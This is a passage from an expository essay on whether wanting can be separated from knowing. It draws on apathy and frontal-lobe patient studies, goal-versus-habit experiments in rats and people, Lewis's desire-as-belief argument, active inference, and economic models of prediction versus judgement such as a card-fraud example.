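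*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar case in KD, a man of 41 with a normal IQ. After his strokes he lost his job and didn't bother to claim unemployment benefit. In one experiment he watched a traffic light on a screen and had to move his eyes to a target when it turned green. The faster he moved, the more money he won, but he was fined a small amount for moving before green, so the best strategy was to anticipate the change. Nineteen healthy men made 42% of their eye movements early enough to count as anticipations or false starts. KD made only 8%, and he didn't improve with practice. In a session an hour after a single dose of L-dopa, his share rose from 14% to 43%. Six healthy men who repeated the task without the drug barely changed. KD later took a drug that acts directly on dopamine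 receptors, and he became more motivated and sociable. This is one patient, and practice may have helped him more than it helped men who had already learned the strategy, but the change was large and fast.

It is less certain that these patients no longer want anything, since they might have wishes that they can't turn into action. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* attributes their inertia to a weakened signal from the basal ganglia, which leaves the frontal cortex less able to select, start and maintain actions. Habib instead places the fault where emotion connects with action. He argues that a general lack of activation does not explain why the patients also seem emotionally flat. The professor's reports of an empty mind also suggest that he was not struggling with wishes he could not carry out. But Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails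 too, so some patients may have a wider problem with starting actions.

### Patients who act but choose badly

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, causes a different problem. *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes EVR, an accountant who lost much of this area when surgeons removed a tumour. His IQ remained well above average, and he reasoned well about moral and social problems in tests. But he went into a business venture that bankrupted him, lost several jobs and divorced twice. He had plenty of facts and initiative, but he had trouble using the facts to make a choice. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' seating plans, menus and atmosphere without deciding where to have dinner.

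Antoine Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied this problem in the laboratory with a gambling task, described in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). Players draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card pays $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. In the other two, each card pays only $50, but every ten cards bring $250 in penalties, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while patients like EVR kept returning to the losing decks.

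To check whether the patients had worked out which decks were bad, Bechara's team stopped the game at intervals and asked ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on (*Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, 1997). Three of the patients eventually explained which decks were bad but still drew from them. The healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients never showed this reaction. Bechara and colleagues concluded that such bodily signals steer people toward good choices before they consciously know which choices are good.

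Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged this conclusion in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. They questioned 20 healthy players in much more detail and found that, by the time players chose well, they could usually say which decks were better. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain the good choices. They did not test patients, so their result does not affect the evidence from the three patients who knew which decks were better but chose badly, though that sample is small.

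The patients may have lost in the original game because they had trouble changing a preference, which is a simpler explanation than that they didn't care about the future. The bad decks pay well before the first large penalty, so a player has to give up an early preference for them. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-Making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, rearranged the cards so that the penalties came sooner, and patients with ventromedial damage then played normally.

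Choices that involve no gambling give firmer evidence of a problem with valuation. In *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making* (2007), Fellows and Farah asked 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy people which item they preferred in each of many pairs. Those with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes were as consistent as the healthy group. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011), Camille, Griffiths and colleagues offered patients bundles of goods at varying prices. Ventromedial patients more often made sets of choices that no fixed ranking of the bundles could explain. They had no trouble choosing, so a person can choose without stable preferences, although the choices will conflict.

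### Goals and habits

An animal that presses a lever for food might press because it wants the food, or because it has come to press whenever it sees the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981) distinguished these explanations in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food, until each group refused that food. They then returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

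The food has to be withheld at the end because, if pressing still produced it, a rat could learn on the spot that pressing leads to something bad. When no food comes, the rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows, that this lever produces this food and that the food is now disgusting. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food did press less. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, and *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) treats sensitivity to a change in the outcome's value as one of its defining features. The review matches the outcome's value with what philosophers call desire, and the estimate of what the action will achieve with what they call belief.

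Adams reported a year later that rats with much more training, 500 rewarded presses instead of 100, kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. This is a habit in the technical sense, meaning that the situation triggers the action whether or not the animal still wants the result, which is the reverse of the professor's condition. A learned policy in a machine can work the same way. *Molecular substrates of action control in cortico-striatal circuits* (Shiflett and Balleine, 2011) describes how the two kinds of control depend on partly different circuits in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia.

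An animal can act toward a goal without reflecting. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, points out that rats, dogs and infants fit their actions to a purpose without any sign of thinking about reasons. A rat that leaves the lever alone needs only to care about the outcome and register how pressing the lever affects it.

Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in people. *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to press buttons for snacks, then ate one snack until they were tired of it. Volunteers trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days did not. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits through longer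 training. *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) describes a later joint experiment by four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of longer training.

A few days of pressing buttons may be too little to create a habit in an adult, or people may notice what the experimenters are testing and think before they press. *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence for something like the second explanation. Volunteers practised one set of responses for days, then learned a revised set, and fell back on the old responses mainly when they had to answer very quickly. So people probably do form habits in the laboratory but can override them if they have a moment to think.

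### Have the patients lost a kind of knowledge?

The mice in the maze knew where the food was and didn't go to it, and overtrained rats press a lever for food they don't want. So in mammals, partly separate systems store facts, register value and start actions. A philosopher who holds that some beliefs motivate can accept this and say that the patients have lost knowledge of what is good or worth doing.

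Some of the evidence fits this reading. The retired police officer ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his old favourites, so he seemed no longer to notice which food was better. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes patients with the same syndrome as unable to picture themselves in any future or to grasp the consequences of doing nothing. John McDowell could say that such people don't see their situation as others do. Rats, too, seem to have to learn that a food is worth less when they aren't hungry. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that hungry rats trained to press for food pressed no less when they were full, unless they had already eaten that food on a full stomach.

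The handgrip experiment is harder to explain in this way, because the patients' skin responded to larger sums of money but their grip did not. But a faster sweat response isn't a judgement that the money is worth an effort, so a defender can say the patients lack that judgement. KD's recovery raises a similar difficulty, because L-dopa gave him no new information about money, yet within an hour he was trying harder to win it. The defender can answer that the drug let him appreciate something he had been blind to, as glasses let someone read a sign without telling them what it says.

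These experiments can't establish which of the two descriptions is right, because both predict the same behaviour. They do show that one kind of knowledge, of where things are and how to carry out a task, can survive when motivation fails. But they concern only brains that evolved in a particular way, and another agent might not keep knowledge and motivation separate. Nobody could remove the two-square vacuum cleaner's motivation and leave its knowledge intact, because the rule "if the square is dirty, suck" serves as both.

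## Can wanting be reduced to believing or predicting?

If the retired police officer never asks for food because he no longer knows that eating is worth doing, then wanting to eat is at least partly a matter of belief. Philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to make this idea precise in two ways. The first holds that wanting something is believing that it would be good. The second, active inference, holds that an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. If either succeeds, a store of knowledge with the right beliefs or predictions could become an agent without having any separate wants.

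### Hiring Meane

David Lewis stated the idea that wanting can be reduced to believing precisely in 1988, in order to refute it. His paper, reprinted as *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999), begins with your philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and co-operative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. A critic of the Humean theory says that your belief moved you against your desire. Lewis replied that desires can be warm or cold, and that a cold desire to hire the best candidate moved you.

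This is much like Hume's appeal to calm passions, and it leaves the same doubt about whether the cold desire exists. But decision theory offers another way to examine the critic's view, because it measures both belief and desire in degrees. In the sequel, *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999), first published in 1996, Lewis summed up the Humean picture by saying that our actions serve our values according to our credences, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The critic then needs a rule that ties values to credences. Lewis proposed this one, which he called Desire as Belief:

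V(A) = P(A is good)

Here A is any claim that might be true, such as "Meane gets the job", and V(A) is how strongly a rational person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 40% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job should want that to degree 0.4.

The rule describes rational people. Ruth Weintraub has pointed out that it would be false as a claim about everyone, because people often fail to want what they think is good. Bradley and Stefánsson add in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that a Humean such as Michael Smith could accept the rule, because it leaves the belief and the desire as separate states. Even so, if the rule is true, anyone who knew all of a rational agent's beliefs could work out what the agent wants.

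### Lewis's refutation

Lewis argued that no rational person can keep to the rule while learning from evidence. The simplest version of the argument has four steps.

1. The rule holds both before and after a person learns something, so V(A) always equals P(A is good).
2. Suppose the person learns that A is true. A rational person then replaces each credence with the credence they previously had given A. By the rule, their desire for A is now P(A is good | A).
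3. Learning that A is true does not change how much they want A. V(A) is an average of the values of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is *given A*. The calculation already assumes A, so learning A leaves the weights alone. Philosophers call this step invariance.
4. Therefore P(A is good) = P(A is good | A). In other words, whether A is true and whether A is good must be probabilistically independent.

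Two independent claims can stop being independent when you learn something new. Suppose you give Meane a 0.5 chance of getting the job, are 0.4 sure that hiring Meane would be good, and give a probability of 0.2 to both. The two are independent, since your probability that hiring Meane would be good, given that Meane gets the job, is 0.2/0.5, which is also 0.4. You then talk to a reliable colleague who knows the result and judges candidates better than you do. The colleague tells you only that the department has either hired Meane or missed a good appointment. This rules out the possibility that Meane was not hired and would not have been a good choice, and the probabilities of the other three possibilities rise in proportion.

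| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane hired, and hiring Meane is good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Meane hired, and hiring Meane is not good | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Meane not hired, but hiring Meane would be good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Meane not hired, and hiring Meane would not be good | 0.30 | 0 |
| P(good) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| P(good, given that Meane is hired) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

P(good) rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so under the rule you should now want Meane hired to degree 0.57. But if you then learned that Meane had been hired, the rule would put your desire at 0.40. By step 3, that news cannot change your desire, so it would have to be both 0.57 and 0.40.

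Loosening the rule so that desire is only proportional to belief doesn't help, because the same factor would appear on both sides of the equation in step 4 and cancel. Requiring only approximate equality doesn't help either, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*, because the gap can be large. If you had given Meane only a 1% chance of the job, the colleague's remark would have raised P(good) from 0.4 to about 0.985, while P(good, given that Meane is hired) would have stayed at 0.4. Lewis's original 1988 proof was more complicated and allowed for evidence that makes something more likely without making it certain.

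Lewis's argument may rule out too much, because it doesn't depend on what "good" means. Christian Piller points out in *Doing What Is Best* that it would also rule out wanting an action because you believe it has the highest expected utility given your own beliefs and preferences, yet Lewis accepted expected utility theory. Piller takes this as a sign that the argument contains a mistake, but Lewis's critics disagree about what the mistake is.

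### Desire as expected goodness

Weintraub and Daskal both argue that Lewis gave his opponents a rule they would not want. One good reason to reject the rule, which has nothing to do with learning, is that it treats being sure that something is good as the same as thinking it very good. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, and equally certain about Bob, so by Lewis's rule you want each rescue to a degree close to 1. You also want both to survive about twice as much as you want only one to. The rule would then require a credence close to 2, but no credence can exceed 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends fell in, your credence that it would be good to save any one of them could be no higher than 1/6.

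Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a rule that allows degrees of goodness. A rational person wants A as much as the goodness they expect if A is true:

V(A) = Σ *i* × P(the world is good to degree *i* | A)

Suppose hiring Meane would lead to a world worth 10 with probability 0.5, one worth 4 with probability 0.3, and one worth 0 with probability 0.2. Then the desire to hire Meane has strength 5 + 1.2 + 0, or 6.2. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule doesn't require a separate credence that hiring Meane is good. The desire depends on credences about whole worlds, which are already conditional on Meane being hired.

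Broome thought that both sides should accept this rule, though they would still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately settle what makes a world good, as Humeans think. The rule is little more than the standard formula of decision theory with "goodness" in place of "value", which makes it safe to accept but a weak argument that beliefs can motivate. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, notes that it gives a motivating role only to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Critics of the Humean theory usually want to say that a belief about one particular thing, such as that giving this money to charity is good, can move someone.

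Lewis also considered a simpler rule of the same kind, V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He called it comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it. But he objected that it makes all rational people with the same beliefs want the same things, and he was looking for a version of the opposing view that did not have this consequence.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that Lewis's own rule turns into something very similar. Let H be the claim that something good happens. H would trivially be good, so by Lewis's rule a rational person wants H to degree 1 and its opposite to degree 0. From this and the averaging formula, Campbell derives that P(A is good) always equals P(H | A). The belief that hiring Meane is good is then a belief about what will happen if the department hires Meane, and the table should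 not have given that belief its own cells. Independence can never fail, because P(H | A) already assumes A and so does not change when you learn A.

Campbell also lets each person have a different H, so people who share all their beliefs need not share their desires. The difficulty is another of Lewis's results, from 1976, that no single proposition has a probability that always matches a conditional probability, except in trivial cases. If that is right, no ordinary proposition could have the role Campbell gives to "A is good". Campbell replies that the 1976 result is disputed and that using it would be a new argument against the rule. Both points are fair, but the rule was attractive because it treated the belief that something is good as an ordinary belief, and this defence puts that in doubt.

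### Can "good" change its meaning?

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it holds the content of "A is good" fixed while the person's credences change. On some theories, the meaning of "good" depends on the speaker, much as the reference of "I" does, and "hiring Meane is good" means roughly "I approve of hiring Meane". If so, your colleague's remark may change both your credences and the proposition you express with those words. The new proposition can then have the credence the rule requires.

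Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition whenever the person's mind changes, we can nearly always find one with a suitable credence. A desire of strength 0.5 matches the belief that a fair coin will land heads, but nobody would say the desire *is* that belief. Hájek and Pettit answer that some serious theories of ethics specify which proposition to choose. For example, many consequentialists say the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results by that person's own credences. What "right for you" refers to then changes with your credences, and the matching proposition isn't chosen merely to save the rule.

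Relativity to the speaker makes disagreement hard to understand. If I say that hiring Meane is good and you deny it, each of us may only be reporting our own attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we can still argue usefully if we assume that our minds work alike, because a difference is then a sign that one of us has made a mistake. This works better for "right", where people can compare their evidence, than for "good". If "good" just means "I approve", a belief about goodness is a belief about oneself. This version therefore doesn't give the critic of the Humean theory what they hoped for, which was a way for learning about the world to create a desire.

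### Wanting what you already have

Other critics attack step 3, which says that learning A does not change how much you want A. Their objection has a precedent in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they do not yet have.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that step 3 conflicts with the decision theory Lewis used, which is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's values measure how welcome a piece of news would be, so anything you already know has the neutral value of zero. Suppose the future would be worth 6 on average if the department hires Meane and 4 if it doesn't, and you think the two equally likely. You expect 5, so hearing that Meane got the job would be worth 1. Once you know it, the same news is worth 0. Similarly, people who are almost certain they will survive the day would be only slightly pleased to hear that they will, but horrified to hear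 that they won't.

Lewis defended invariance by arguing that a complete description of a possible world includes the truth about what is good in it, so our opinions about goodness cannot affect the world's value. He gave the extreme example of a world in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer forever. He had to say that this would be good, although he thought that pain is in fact no good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the defence needs peculiar propositions that include claims about their own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

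The dispute is partly about what V measures. Williams sets out Lewis's argument with the worth of each complete outcome held fixed. On that scale, hiring Meane is worth 6 both before and after the news, and step 3 is correct. On Jeffrey's scale, its value drops from 1 to 0, and step 3 is false. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the ranking of worlds need not change when the number does. But if the rule applies to Jeffrey's numbers, your estimate of how good it is that Meane got the job must fall to neutral when you hear the news, even if you have learned nothing bad about Meane. They conclude that claims of the form "this is good to degree *i*" change their content as a person learns. In effect, "good" means something like "better than expected". That is a reasonable measure of hope but an odd account of moral belief.

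Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, offer a defence that leaves "good" alone. They separate plain facts, such as who got the job, from evaluative facts, such as what makes an appointment good. If a person treats the two as independent and learns only plain facts, Lewis's rule and invariance can both hold forever. The colleague's remark causes trouble because it mixes the two kinds of fact. Bradley and List therefore say that three claims cannot all be true:

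- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is good.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for A.
- A's being true and A's being good are sometimes correlated.

Humeans reject the first claim. Someone who keeps it must reject the second or the third. The third is very hard to give up, since if a department usually chooses well, the fact that it chose someone is evidence that the choice was good. But then the second claim no longer looks obvious. If you trust the department's judgement and hear that it hired Meane, you may well come to think better of the appointment, without any paradox.

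### Causes and evidence

Step 3 also depends on treating an action as evidence. Carrying an umbrella is evidence of rain but does not cause it. In causal decision theory, the value of carrying one depends on how likely rain would be if you carried it, which is the same as how likely you think rain is. If you then notice an umbrella in your hand and remember that you took it after reading the forecast, you will think rain more likely, so learning that you are carrying the umbrella (A) raises the value of carrying it.

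Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested that a defender of Desire as Belief could reply in this way. They mentioned two other replies: that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents, and that decision theory may be unable to express what critics of Hume believe. They also proved a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result, so their paper does not only support the critics.

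Williams found that whether causal decision theory escapes Lewis's argument depends on how one states the theory. In two common versions, the argument returns for people who already know the relevant chances or know what depends on what. A third version avoids the argument. It is based on what would happen if the person acted, and treats "A is good" as "if A were true, something good would be true". But Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice.

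Suppose the devil offers you two sweets to play a game in which a fair coin is tossed many times, and you go to hell if every toss lands heads. If you refuse, you get one sweet. According to some leading theories of "would", it is true that the coin would not land heads every time. Under the third version, the risk of hell then has no weight, so you should play for the extra sweet. Under a version based on chances, you should refuse. Defenders could adopt a different theory of "would", but Bradley and Stefánsson's example of Ann and Bob also counts against the causal form of the simple rule.

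Broome's rule and more complicated versions of Lewis's are the parts of the first programme that survive. They show that decision theory allows beliefs about goodness to fix a rational person's desires, but not that any human desire is such a belief. They also require beliefs about how good each outcome is, which the endgame table does not supply. Blackburn's point about the lecturer still applies to anyone who has those beliefs.

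### Goals written as predictions

Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, and Karl Friston is its best-known developer. Levine (2026) compares it with utility maximisation step by step in *Math for AI Safety*. Active inference agents and utility maximisers both use a world model to update their beliefs about things they can't directly see, but they represent goals differently.

The central quantity is surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it observes. Using natural logarithms, an event with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Finding the best possible belief after each observation can take too much computation, so the agent looks for a good belief within a simpler set. It does this by minimising "free energy", which is the surprise of the observation plus a penalty for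 how far the agent's belief is from the best one. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief.

To choose actions, the agent also needs a goal distribution, which assigns a probability to each thing it might observe. The more it favours an observation, the higher the probability. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is therefore surprising, and the creature puts on a coat. For each course of action the agent calculates an expected free energy and prefers a low one:

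expected free energy = expected surprise, judged by the goal distribution − expected information

The first part of this formula is utility maximisation in another notation. Raising the number *e* to the power of each utility, then dividing each result by their total, turns the utilities into a goal distribution whose probabilities add up to 1. If a chess player gives a win a utility of 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the goal distribution is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The surprises are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, so each surprise is 2.41 minus the utility.

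The player now chooses between a safe move that guarantees a draw and a risky one that wins 60% of the time and loses 40%. The risky move has higher expected utility (1.2 against 1) and lower expected surprise (1.21 against 1.41), so the two methods make the same choice by the same margin. They always will if the agent ignores the second part of the formula. Levine says that any bounded utility function over observations can be written as a goal distribution in this way.

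The second part rewards the agent for actions that it expects to teach it something. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate this with a small simulated maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and an agent that enters an arm can never leave. A third location has a cue that shows where the cheese is. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will help it reach the cheese. It still goes to the cue first, because reading it provides one bit of information, and then goes to the cheese. A utility maximiser would visit the cue only if it planned far enough ahead to see that the cue was useful. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for such planning that takes less computation.

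The substitute can distort choices. Suppose the chess player could have either a certain win or a lottery that gives a win, draw or loss with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The certain win has an expected surprise of 0.41 and provides no information, so its expected free energy is 0.41. The lottery has a higher expected surprise, 0.83, but its result provides 0.83 of information, so its expected free energy is 0. By Levine's formula, the player should prefer the lottery. The effect almost disappears if the utilities are multiplied by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, because the goal distribution then gives a win a probability of more than 0.9999. The same multiplication would not change an ordinary utility maximiser's choices. An active inference agent therefore needs to know how strong its preferences are compared with its curiosity, which a utility function does not have to specify.

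### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay in it, because nothing there will surprise it. People and animals don't do this. Critics of active inference call this the dark-room problem.

Friston replied in 2012, in a published dialogue with Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark, that a dark room holds little surprise only for an animal that evolution or its own development has prepared to live in one. Human beings expect to eat, move about and meet other people, so a long stay in an empty room would be very surprising for them. The information term also gives an agent a reason to leave, since it can learn nothing more from a dark room it already knows.

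The reply explains why the agent leaves the dark room, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. A prisoner who has been locked in a dark cell for years correctly predicts that tomorrow will be dark too. If the prisoner were minimising surprise relative to that prediction, the cell would be ideal. To explain why the prisoner wants to leave, Friston needs a second set of expectations that years of darkness have not corrected. Levine makes the same point formally. The dark room is a problem only if the agent uses its own predictions as its goal distribution, and one standard answer is to keep the two separate.

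An expectation that persists despite contrary evidence and leads the agent to change the world to match it has the direction of fit that Michael Smith attributed to desire. When the creature in Levine's example is cold, it keeps 37°C as its standard and puts on a coat, whereas it would lower its prediction if it were really predicting its temperature.

### Has desire gone, or only the word?

Some supporters of the predictive approach have hoped to do without desire as a separate state. Clark called the resulting picture a desert landscape, because it uses expectations alone to explain what other theories explain with desires, rewards and costs. Colin Klein objected in 2018 that purely predictive theories cannot account for motivation and that the dark room problem is a symptom of this. In his view, the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. He allowed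 that a more general principle of minimising free energy might avoid the problem, but only as an idealisation that is not literally true of real creatures.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer answered in 2022 that active inference includes desires, though its equations do not use the word. They distinguished models of movement from models of decision. In a model of movement, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes raise the arm to match. Nothing in such a model needs to count as a desire. A model of decision, however, has terms that represent which outcomes the agent wants and how much. They illustrated this with simulated agents, some of which leave a dark room to gain information and others to gain a reward.

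Their answer defends active inference by giving up the reduction. Wilson and colleagues, including Friston, took the same position in 2026. They say that active inference keeps the classical division between beliefs, which are probabilities for how things are, and desires, which are "prior preferences" for what the agent will observe. The division matters in their maze because two agents could agree completely about how the maze works, like the parent and the player at the chessboard, and still act differently. An agent that likes cheese goes to the cue first, but they note that one that preferred to see the same thing twice in a row would go straight into an arm.

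Active inference shows that beliefs and goals can be written in the same mathematical form, which is a significant discovery if brains use that form for both. But two distributions of the same form can have different roles. For example, a weather forecast might give rain a probability of 0.7 and a goal distribution might give staying dry the same probability. Researchers who want a predictor without preferences would have to keep the forecast and leave out the goal distribution.

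## What must be added to a prediction before it yields a decision?

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is not enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. You also have to weigh how much you would mind carrying one on a dry day against how much you would mind getting wet. The economist Joshua Gans uses this example in an interview, UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, and calls this weighing judgement. Gans has worked out how judgement and prediction fit together with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, who are also at the University of Toronto. They define prediction as using information you have to produce information you lack, and they regard recent AI as a steep fall in its cost. They mostly use "judgement" to mean valuing the possible outcomes rather than discernment.

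### A card payment with a 10% chance of fraud

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, use card fraud to show what a decision needs besides a prediction. A bank will approve a payment it knows is legitimate and refuse one it knows is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a fraud detector gives a payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent payment costs either bank in this example $100, and correct decisions cost nothing. Declining a legitimate payment offends the customer, which costs an average of $5 at one bank, where customers tolerate it, and $20 at the other, where they often close their accounts.

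| | Offended customer costs $5 | Offended customer costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of declining | 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 | 0.9 × $20 = $18 |
| Expected cost of approving | 0.1 × $100 = $10 | 0.1 × $100 = $10 |
| Better action | Decline | Approve |

The two banks have the same prediction but should do opposite things. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general rule that a bank should decline when the probability of fraud is at least *c*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the cost of offending a customer and *f* is the cost of a fraud. The cut-off is 5/105, or 4.8%, for the first bank and 20/120, or 16.7%, for the second. The detector's prediction is 10%, so only the first bank should decline.

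### What information is worth

By preventing every mistake, a perfect detector would save the first bank $4.50 and the second $10 on a payment like this one, so the second bank should be willing to pay more than twice as much for the same information. A bank should pay nothing for the detector if neither mistake cost it anything, or if its customers never minded a declined card, since it could then decline every doubtful payment for free. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, makes the same point about any decision in which one action is best in every case.

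Imperfect information is worth something to a bank only if it might change what the bank does. Suppose a better detector divides the payments with a 10% chance of fraud into two equal groups, one with a 6% chance and one with a 14% chance. The first bank would still decline both groups and the second would still approve both, so neither would gain. If the detector instead divided the payments into equal groups with 2% and 18% chances of fraud, both banks would gain. The first could approve the safer group, which would cut its average cost per payment from $4.50 to $3.05. The second could decline the riskier group, which would cut its average cost from $10 to $9.20.

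Gans proves that, for yes-or-no questions such as whether a payment is fraudulent, better information never makes the expected result worse, because the bank can always ignore it. But a system without costs or preferences would have no such reason to learn one fact before another. An active inference agent would still give the 6% and 14% split some weight, because its formula gives value to information itself.

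### The decision as a diagram

An influence diagram is a probability network with decision and value nodes added. In a probability network, ovals stand for uncertain things and arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The bank's network has an oval for whether the payment is fraudulent, with an arrow to an oval for the detector's reading. A program can use this network to calculate the chance of fraud from the reading, which is all a pure predictor does.

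To turn the network into an influence diagram, an analyst adds a rectangle for the choice between approving and declining. An arrow from the reading to the rectangle means that the bank sees the reading before it chooses. The analyst then adds a diamond for the cost to the bank, with arrows from the rectangle and from the fraud oval:

- Fraud → Reading → Approve or decline → Cost
- Fraud → Cost

The diamond holds a table of four costs: $0 for each correct decision, $100 for an approved fraud, and $5 or $20 for an offended customer. For each reading, the program calculates the expected cost of both options and picks the cheaper one. To find the value of perfect information, the analyst adds an arrow from the fraud oval to the rectangle and sees how far the expected cost falls. For a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, it falls by $4.50 if an offended customer costs $5, and by $10 if one costs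 $20.

The two banks' diagrams differ only in one entry in the diamond. If the analyst erases the diamond, the program can still calculate every probability, but it has no basis for choosing an option. If the analyst instead replaces the rectangle with an oval for what a bank clerk will do, the program can forecast the clerk's decisions and their cost, but it no longer makes a decision itself.

### When nobody has worked out the payoffs

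The two banks already know what their mistakes cost. Economists usually assume that decision-makers know this, but Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, considers the assumption highly unrealistic. Prat gives the example of a university that uses AI to choose among applicants. A program can learn from past students to predict an applicant's grades. It is much harder to say what admitting someone with high grades is worth to the university, whose reputation and finances depend on what its graduates become.

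Agrawal and colleagues therefore modelled a decision-maker who has to spend time discovering the payoffs. Their model has a safe action, whose payoff is known, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Suppose you are invited to a party. Staying at home is safe and worth 6 to you. The party is equally likely to be loud or quiet, and you have never thought about whether you would enjoy either kind. For each kind, going is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to you. A machine can predict which kind of party it will be, but you have to think to find out how much you would enjoy it.

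If thinking costs nothing, there are four cases:

- **No prediction and no judgement.** Going is worth 5 on average, so you stay at home and get 6.
- **Prediction only.** You learn that the party will be loud, but going is still worth 5 on average. You stay at home and get 6.
- **Judgement only.** You go if you find that you would enjoy both kinds, which has a probability of 1/4. If you would enjoy only one, going is an even bet between 10 and 0, so you stay at home. The average is 7.
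- **Both.** You go whenever you would enjoy the kind of party it will be, which is half the time. The average is 8.

Predicting whether a party will be loud doesn't by itself help you decide whether to go if you expect to enjoy loud and quiet parties equally. If you already suspected that you hate loud parties, the prediction might change your plans, but you would have made part of the value judgement beforehand.

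In the model, each attempt to judge one state delays the decision and may fail. Let *k* be the average share of the payoff's value left after the delay. If each attempt succeeds with probability λ, and each period of waiting multiplies the payoff's value by δ, then *k* = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ). Thinking loses none of the payoff's value when *k* is 1, but when *k* is 0.8, thinking about one kind of party reduces whatever you go on to gain by a fifth.

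| *k* | Best plan without a prediction | Its value | Value with a perfect prediction | Gain from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Stay at home | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Stay at home | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | Think about one kind, then decide | 6.21 | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 0.96 | Think about one kind, then the other if you would enjoy the first | 6.57 | 7.68 | 1.11 |
| 1.00 | The same | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

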